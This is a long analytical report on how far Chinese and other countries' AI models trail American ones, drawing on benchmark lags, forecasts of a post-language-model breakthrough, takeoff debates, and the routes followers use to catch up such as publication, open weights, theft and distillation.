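| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
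| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 is close to the American models on well-known public tests but far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 with restricted problems. A developer can tune a model to a public test, by training on similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best on it, without making the model better at much else. That probably explains some of the pattern. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses challenges from a public platform, so some of the difference must come from hard, many-step tasks of a kind that DeepSeek's own report left out.

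CAISI combined the results using a simpler method related to the ECI's. This method assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty, and it gives each of five fields equal weight. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so if V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

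CAISI's estimate of the lag was higher because it gave equal weight to computer security and abstract reasoning, where V4 was weakest. A suite with more mathematics would have given a shorter lag. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which would be a reason for more suspicion if Epoch's figures were very different.

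The lag was somewhat shorter on hacking alone. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks. The Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

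UK AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months does not predict how quickly open models will repeat the jumps of April. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before Mythos Preview. A follower that is a few months behind the leader's earlier models can be much further behind its newest ones if the leader has just made a jump.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at building web pages on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of test scores. By mid-September it was ninth, after several American companies released new models, according to The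 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Estimates of K3's lag behind American models depend heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the first available results. These estimates compared K3 with its nearest American equivalents. Fitting trend lines to each country's best models instead raised them to 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively.

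The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. K3 was strong at both but weak at advanced mathematics, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own list, which included no tests of serious mathematics or computer security.

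When extended, the trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. This disagreement is a good reason not to trust either forecast very far. The ECI still gives the better estimate of the gap in July 2026, because it covers more kinds of ability and allows for how hard each test is.

A joint evaluation supports the longer lag, at least for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

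But K3, which came a month after GLM-5.2, was much more capable. It finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done that before, all of them closed, and the best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten.

### Percentages and months

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent.

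Such numbers are a poor measure of how far one country trails another in time. Stanford's figure compares ratings on Arena, where the top models score around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. With that lead, people would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 percent of the time. The percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 percent without changing how often each model wins.

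The same percentage gap in score can also mean very different lags in time. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September was twice what Claude Opus 5 had scored in July. A follower that matched Opus 5 on the day Astra came out would have been 52 percent behind in score but six weeks behind in time. On a test where the best models are already close to the maximum score, a 3 percent gap could mean a lag of a year.

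Even a gap in months can be measured in two ways. Epoch and the two government institutes estimate how long ago American models were at China's present level. Someone planning ahead wants to know how long China will take to reach America's present level. Suppose China is 8 points behind, and the American record is rising by 15 points a year and the Chinese one by 12. The United States was at China's level 6.4 months ago (8/15 of a year), but China needs 8 months to reach America's present level (8/12 of a year). The two figures are the same only if both countries improve at the same pace.

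The difference was large for K3. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Trend lines for Moonshot and Zhipu alone gave dates in late December 2026.

American companies also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch AI lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low. But adding Mythos Preview to the data doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was far below its level. It only increases the distance K3 still has to cover. Release dates also hide part of the American lead, and scaling01 suspects that longer safety testing at American companies adds about a month. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before it was announced.

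Lee's estimates are close to the measured gaps. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind and was now about three months behind in some core technologies. This was a particularly good moment for China, two months after DeepSeek released R1, but three months was still slightly optimistic, since the smallest gap Epoch measured is four months. In 2026 he put the gap at about six months, close to what Epoch and UK AISI measured.

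The lag fell steeply from GPT-3 to o1 and has not clearly fallen since. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on Zhipu's August model, calls it strange that American companies still can't extend their lead despite having so many more resources. Public opinion has followed the headlines more than the measurements. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations kept showing China months behind while commentators kept describing it as catching up or even winning. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

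### The end of 2026

In *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, Shen (2026) reported that Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's top model before the end of the year. That model was then Claude Fable 5. By the last months of the year it was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and was also behind OpenAI, Google and Meta.

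K3.1 Pro's 18-point deficit isn't comparable with K3's position in July because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that puts the gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware itself suggests the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a guess, as nobody had yet measured the effect of tighter American restrictions.

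EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) reports a more favourable result on a different index, where K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. But the same article puts it well behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, by 11 or 12 points. The two results seem to conflict in the same way as those for K3.

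No evaluation published by early December appears to show a Chinese model equal to Mythos Preview at hacking or to GPT-6 Astra overall. If so, the lag was at least eight months for Mythos Preview and at least three for Astra. The lag for Mythos Preview is already longer than Epoch's average for China, though UK AISI had singled out that model as an unusually large advance.

### France, South Korea, the Gulf, Japan and India

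Outside the United States and China, France has the best-documented record. Mistral Medium 3, which the Paris company Mistral AI released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, about the same as OpenAI's o1-preview from eight months earlier. A lag of eight months would be almost as short as China's average, but the score could easily be several points too high, since its interval runs from 124.9 to 136.5. The best Chinese model at the time scored more than 4 points higher.

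The United Arab Emirates entered early, in May 2023, when its Technology Innovation Institute released the open-weight model Falcon-40B. It scores 103.5 in Epoch AI's data, about 15 points below OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was 14 months old at the time. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5.

South Korea had a model possibly as good as GPT-3 within a year of GPT-3's release. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models and set a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. LG's K-EXAONE came first in the government's January 2026 review. It scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best American models scored about 50, so on that measure it was well short of the target.

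Japan and India have so far had more modest aims or started later. In May 2024 a group of Japanese universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, trained on the national supercomputer with roughly a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3 four years earlier. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model. The following month Sarvam released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, and in February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

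Few of these models have results on enough of the same tests to estimate their lag in months. K2 Think and Sarvam's first release are also hard to credit to one country, because much of their ability came from the Chinese and French models they were built on. A country that adapts a foreign open-weight model can be only months behind the frontier without being able to train such a model itself.

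## A future breakthrough that overtakes today's systems

Some of the people who built deep learning expect a new method to replace the large language model. If they are right, it could overtake every system built so far, and another country might use it to take the lead. No such method has yet produced a result that we could date or compare with a trend, so the argument for expecting one depends on what today's systems can't do and on how later methods replaced earlier ones.

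### What the new method would add

Yann LeCun, the pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict how a physical situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He told a Paris audience in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). As evidence, he said in Seoul a month later that no robot can match a ten-year-old and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)).

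He also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 115 trillion bytes. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes each. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn to speak and reason.

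LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers, s, and a later scene into another list, s′. A second network tries to predict s′ from s and the action that came between them. Training reduces

(predicted s′ − actual s′)²

added up over the whole list. Because the system predicts a summary and not every pixel, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. There is a catch: the first network could bring the error to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, so developers have to add a penalty for that. A co-founder of AMI Labs says the company is still at the research stage and has no timetable for a product, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

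Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a milder claim. In a November 2025 interview, which 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data and compute would still help but would be unlikely to repeat the leaps of the past decade. He thinks the basic weakness of today's models is that they generalise far worse than people do. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has kept its method secret. In August 2026 investors and commentators hinted that it was about to release a model that could keep learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported these rumours.

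The most commonly mentioned gap in today's systems is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Developers fix a model's parameters before they release it. The model can read notes about yesterday's work, but it doesn't absorb the experience as a new employee would. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system trained to imitate people's writing can't be turned into a real continual learner. He expects the successor to today's systems to use a learning algorithm like the human brain's, an algorithm he thinks is fairly simple.

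Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over whether the obstacle is technical. One suggested that it is mainly economic. A company that replaces its best model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy learn separately, since the customer would have to start again after every upgrade. Another pointed out that an assistant would be useless in practice if it needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task a person picks up in five or ten.

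The sceptics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) describe six possible successors, including systems that combine neural networks with logic, robots that learn from physical experience, chips that imitate neurons, and quantum computing. They note that people hailed each earlier approach to AI as the start of a new age, but each eventually gave way to another. They add that a successor is often obvious only in retrospect, which fits Lee's experience with the transformer.

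Others think that extending present methods will be enough. The best general capability score was still rising by about 16 points a year in September 2026. Developers fixed much of language models' weakness at long chains of reasoning by adding more training to the same transformer architecture. Even LeCun grants that language models do well at coding and mathematics. Much AI research consists of coding and mathematics, so language models might help to find whatever they themselves lack. None of this answers his point about robots, since most of the tests behind the score are text-based. The two sides disagree partly over whether an AI has to understand the physical world to matter.

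### An estimate based on age

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepted for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new method, and estimated how soon one would come. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally important method in about nine more years, with a one-in-four chance of it arriving within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expected a successor to deep learning as a whole in about sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance of it arriving within five.

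These figures follow from a short argument. Suppose that today is a random moment in a method's reign, so the share of the reign that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A method that is a years old will last more than t further years only if the share already passed is less than a/(a + t). Therefore

P(still leading after t more years) = a / (a + t)

Under this formula, the transformer has a 50 percent chance of still leading in nine years (t = a). It has a 75 percent chance of still leading in three years (t = a/3), so the chance of a successor by then is 25 percent. There is also a 10 percent chance that the transformer will still lead in 81 years.

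The physicist J. Richard Gott made this rule famous. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, he gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

One lucky example proves little, and the derivation has a flaw. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that it works for something picked at random whose age is unknown, but once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves bet that it wouldn't, and offered Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before doubling their ages. Caves concluded that the rule makes sense only when nothing is known about the relevant time scale.

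Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends the rule as a default for people who have no model of what drives AI progress. That is reasonable, but there is some evidence about the time scales. Alexander's list of landmarks, from the multi-layer network of 1967 to the reasoning models of 2024, has gaps of 43, seven, five and two years. The list mixes large advances with smaller ones, so it doesn't supply a better forecast, but it suggests that forecasters have more to go on than a method's age.

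"Lasts as long again" can also mean two different things. Alexander's figures treat a method's age as the median of its remaining life. The version in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) sets the average remaining life in proportion to age. If the average equals the age, the probability of still leading becomes the square of a/(a + t), and successors arrive much sooner:

| Chance that a successor has arrived | Transformer, median equals age | Transformer, average equals age | Deep learning, median equals age | Deep learning, average equals age |
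|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 1.4 years | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 3.7 years | 16 years | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 19 years | 144 years | 35 years |

Under the median version, the average remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long reigns dominate it. Neither version is better justified than the other.

The choice of predecessor matters just as much. If the missing method only needs to be as important as reasoning models, which were two years old, the median wait is two years. If it has to replace neural networks, the median wait is more than 70 years. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, say the field went wrong at about those points. The estimate therefore starts from their premises, but it can't show which of them is right.

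Counting in calendar years also ignores the growth of the field. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises by 20 percent a year and the rule applies to the amount of work done instead of calendar years. The next 3.2 years would then contain as much work as the nine years since the transformer, so the median would fall from nine years to 3.2. Alexander expects such growth to speed up breakthroughs, so he treats his figures as an upper limit. But if each breakthrough takes more work than the last, the two effects could cancel out, as he says they usually have in other fields.

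The age of a method can therefore support the rough claim that a successor within five years is quite possible, but it can't be used to predict a date. This estimate also covers only the time until the successor is invented, and people may need years to recognise it. Alexander thinks a new method would spread faster than the transformer did, because companies spent most of the five years before ChatGPT scaling up their models, and they now have the chips.

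### Whether it would cause a jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress towards very powerful AI would probably be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system that does something extremely well, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one. If the ability is valuable, people will already be using the weaker system and paying to improve it, so the better one will arrive in a world that earlier versions have already changed. Christiano didn't expect progress to be slow. He predicted only that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

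His argument depends on many people working on the problem and on partial success being valuable. Both conditions seem to hold for AI in general. They are less certain for any one new method, though plenty of money is now going into the search for new methods. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, founded within a two-year period, that have raised a total of $23 billion.

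Yudkowsky replied that some abilities have thresholds. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet chimpanzees have developed nothing close to space travel. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so large improvements were still available, whereas AI companies constantly select for useful abilities. His answer fits AI Impacts' data, in which jumps were rarest on the measures people cared about most.

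Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the nuclear chain reaction. If each fission sets off k more on average, then 1,000 rounds of fission shrink the reaction about 23,000-fold at k = 0.99 and multiply it about 21,000-fold at k = 1.01. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor, could see the threshold at k = 1 coming because it measured k as it improved the materials and design. The value rose from about 0.87 in the team's first test pile in 1941 to 1.0006 in the Chicago reactor in December 1942. An outsider looking only at the energy released would have seen a jump instead of this steady progress. For AI, nobody knows which quantity corresponds to k, or whether there is one.

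Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded one pair of conflicting forecasts. In 2022 Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced scores that would have earned gold. Someone who had given the two men's views equal odds should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This is a small update, and it concerns the speed of progress more than its smoothness, because a fast but steady trend could also have produced the result.

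Byrnes makes the most detailed case for a sudden arrival. In his essay series *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models were useful early because they copied human behaviour from text, long before they could work much out for themselves. A brain-like system would instead have to learn nearly everything by its own efforts. It would therefore seem unimpressive until its learning algorithm worked well, and by then it would be close to surpassing people. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research.

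This is a real gap in Christiano's argument, because a weaker version that nobody finds useful attracts no customers and little money. Neural networks before 2012 are a partial precedent. Byrnes's figure, though, rests on a theory of how the brain learns, and nobody has built a system that confirms it. The closest example is AlphaGo Zero, which also started from nothing. But it came after a weaker and very famous AlphaGo, and it learned in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice.

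A new method can improve very fast without causing a jump when it takes the lead. Suppose the best language models gain 15 points a year on the general index, and a new method starts far below them but gains 60. When it catches up, the record starts rising faster. Two months later, the new method is 7.5 points above the old trend, which is half a year of progress at the old rate. If its developers release nothing until six months after it catches up, the public sees a system 22.5 points above the old trend, or a year and a half ahead. Much of the apparent jump would come from the gap between releases.

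Alexander expects a smooth handover for a different reason. He argues that the leading companies have little incentive to risk switching while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know of, find one that works and continue at the old pace from where they left off. Reasoning models arrived as scaling alone was getting very expensive, which supports his account of when companies switch, but progress afterwards was faster than before.

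### AI systems that do AI research

A jump could also come without any new method if AI systems took over the research that improves them. Better systems would then do better or faster research, which would produce still better systems. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Economists and AI forecasters often describe this with a single number, r: how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when researchers double all the research they have ever done. Assume that AI does all the research and that its speed rises in proportion to its efficiency. Each doubling then takes

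2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the pace is constant. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last. If it is above 1, they come faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Ahead of a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60 months | 0 |
| 1.2 | 89% | 38 months | 22 months |
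| 2 | 71% | 20 months | 40 months |

Even with the strong loop in the last row, a thousandfold gain arrives only a little over three years early, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But five of the ten doublings happen in the last three months. If a company released one model at the start of those three months and another at the end, it would appear to have made a sudden 32-fold gain, which would have taken two and a half years at the original pace.

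The example probably overstates the loop's effect. Some published estimates of r for existing software are above 1, and others are below it. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a two-month training run still takes two months even if the system that planned it thinks faster. However, such research could also find ways to use chips better.

In the strongest recent claim, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning appeared in a revised prospectus for its stock-market listing, which the newsletter writer Zvi quoted in *AI #193* in November 2026. The company's 2025 safety policy had used a similar term for making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. A prospectus has to both list risks and interest investors, so the warning is worth taking seriously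 but is not a measurement.

Doubling the pace of progress for a year would put AI one year ahead of its trend by the end of that year. Getting ten years ahead in the same time would require eleven times the usual pace. General capability scores stayed close to their trend up to September 2026 and showed no such acceleration. The scores may lag behind progress inside the companies, and the trend may already include the effects of some automation. AI assistance could be replacing other sources of progress that are running out, which would keep the trend line straight.

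In *AI #195*, a later issue, Zvi says that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. He notes that Christiano had just gone on a podcast to warn about this. Christiano is the leading advocate of the view that progress is gradual, but he evidently doesn't think gradual progress is safe or slow.

### Which country would gain

Lee expected the discoverer, probably the United States, to gain. But an older economic theory paper, *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993), proposed that a country's success with one technology can stop it from adopting the next.

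The model has two countries, called Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Both can grow food equally well, but a country gets better at manufacturing the more it has made, because its firms learn from one another. Britain starts ahead, so it makes all the manufactured goods while America grows all the food. If three-quarters of the world's spending goes on manufactured goods, British workers earn three times as much as American workers.

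Now a new manufacturing method appears. A British worker makes 12 units a day with the old method, thanks to long experience, but anyone would make only six with the new one at first. If an American earns 1 a day and a Briton earns 3, costs work out as follows:

| Producer and method | Daily wage | Units a day | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old method | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Britain, new method | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
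| America, new method | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

It makes sense for British firms to ignore the new method and for American firms to adopt it. America then gains experience, and because the new method has more room for improvement, American workers eventually make more than 12 units a day. American wages overtake British wages, and Britain ends up growing food. British firms could have avoided this by switching together, but no single firm had a reason to go first, since the benefits of its experience would have gone to the whole country.

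One inspiration for the theory was the Netherlands, which was richer than Britain in 1700 and left cotton spinning to the English. Brezis and her colleagues also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's economy stagnated instead. The theory describes what can happen but doesn't predict when it will.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging. One is that the new method must eventually be much better than the old one, which is true of the predicted breakthrough by definition. Another is that the new method must at first look worse to experienced producers. This is plausibly true too, since world models can't yet compete with chatbots at anything most customers pay for.

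The other two conditions are a large difference in wages and little overlap between the skills that the old and new methods need. Wages matter much less in AI than in cotton spinning, because the largest cost is compute. China doesn't get advanced chips more cheaply than the United States does, and American export controls make them scarcer there. A company that moves chips from a profitable language model to an unproven idea does give up some profit, which works rather like Britain's high wages. But a Chinese company with few chips and a successful language model faces the same problem. New laboratories with no chatbot business give up the least, and SSI, one of the best funded, has its offices in California and Israel.

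Experience also carries over if the old and new methods run on the same chips. SSI trained its systems on Google's chips and in July 2026 agreed to use Nvidia's too, which should increase its training capacity tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). A company that can already run tens of thousands of such chips together could use the chips and most of that skill for a new kind of model. Under those conditions the economists' mechanism is weak, and Lee's view that the United States would gain is the better guess. However, the benefit may go to whoever has the money and the machines, even if the discovery is made elsewhere. AlexNet was a Canadian discovery, but an American company bought the team.

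Leadership can also change hands without a breakthrough. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) models countries that learn from both their own inventions and foreign ones. In the model, the lead can pass back and forth indefinitely if knowledge crosses borders easily enough. AI research crosses borders easily, which also keeps each lead short.

How fast other countries catch up could depend on what kind of system replaces today's. World models may need recordings of machines and factories that nobody can download from the internet. LeCun told his Seoul audience that South Korea could contribute through its manufacturing. The same reasoning would favour China, much as Lee once thought China's phone payments would give it an advantage. Chips that imitate neurons would make experience with today's chips less valuable and give followers a better chance to catch up. And if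 Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need very little compute, a lead in chips would matter little, and any country with a few good researchers and the published idea could build one.

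## What made copying fast or slow

The table compares the main cases and adds AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Each lag is the time until someone in another country matched the result, with DeepMind's programs counted as British.

| Case | Years early | Lag to first foreign equal | Method published? | Cost of rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 | 4.1 years (Soviet Union) | In outline; spies supplied the design | Reactors and factories |
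| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | 8 days (China) | The work it built on, but not yet the formula | Powders and an ordinary furnace |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6, possibly over 10 | Up to 14 months (several countries) | Yes, with code | Two gaming cards, about $1,000 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | A few | 12 to 22 months (China) | Yes | Unknown |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Not measured | About 6 months (United States) | Yes, without code | About 74 GPU-years |
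| GPT-3, 2020 | About 1 | 12 to 17 months (South Korea or China) | Mostly | $1.7 million to $12 million for the final run |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Not measured | Near-copy after 7 months (United States) | In outline until July 2021 | About 5 GPU-years for the near-copy |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Under 2 | 4 months (China) | No | About a fifth of the compute DeepSeek had used for its base model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Roughly on trend, but early in hacking | At least 8 months | No | Unknown |

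Larger jumps did not reliably produce longer leads. The bomb was the biggest jump and took the longest to copy, but the superconductor came 140 years ahead of trend and its lead lasted eight days.

Six of the cases have both an estimated jump and a completed lag. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For these six cases, the rank correlation between jump and lag is only 0.3 or 0.4, and random shuffling would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. Without the superconductor, it rises to 0.8 or 0.9, so the result depends too much on one case to prove much.

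The cost of rebuilding explains the two extremes better. AlexNet fits less well because it was cheap to rebuild but took up to 14 months to match, though followers could only show an equal score at the next annual contest. The cases also differ in how many rivals were trying and how close they already were, so nine cases are too few to isolate the effect of cost either.

### Publication and proof that something works

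Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up. The developer can invent better methods than the leaders, reimplement the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could put it ahead of them. Each route closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders. For example, a method that halves the compute everyone needs leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

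Publication helps leaders as well as followers, because leaders read their rivals' papers too. Those papers have also become less informative. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but gave almost none of this information in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

Sometimes rivals need only learn that something is possible, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. But Landy had already been running within a few seconds of that time. The quickest followers in the table were also close already. Zhao's group in Beijing was already baking ceramics, and DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning method before o1 appeared.

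A small but capable academic team got most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months, with only a general description of the program to work from. DeepMind revealed its results at a contest in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own version, RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the true shape, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. The details the team lacked probably account for some of the remaining gap.

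Copying a model takes time even when the method is known. A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train an equal one, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Followers also have to run their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the work of research.

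### People, open weights and theft

Pilz and colleagues thought that, as less research was published, improvements spread mainly through employees changing companies. People can move to or from the leading companies, but higher pay attracts them to the leaders. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Experienced people also need the means to build, as Britain found with its bomb programme.

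Open weights let a follower skip the training run, and a developer can't recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. In 2023 the obvious example was Meta's Llama 2, which let other countries build on American work. By 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so open weights mainly helped other countries build on Chinese work, as Abu Dhabi's K2 Think did. Whether companies release their weights depends on business decisions that change quickly. Baidu opened a model after seeing DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed.

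A country that stole a closed model's parameters would also have an equally good model at once, though not necessarily the ability to build the next one. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after its spies obtained a bomb design, but a country with enough chips could run a stolen model without a comparable delay. Thieves can also steal engineering secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese ventures.

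### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the route most likely to help followers. In strict distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its answers, so rivals train on those instead.

It is hard to measure how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit. Another clue is that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although small models usually know fewer facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The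 follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and the leader can withhold its best model from most customers.

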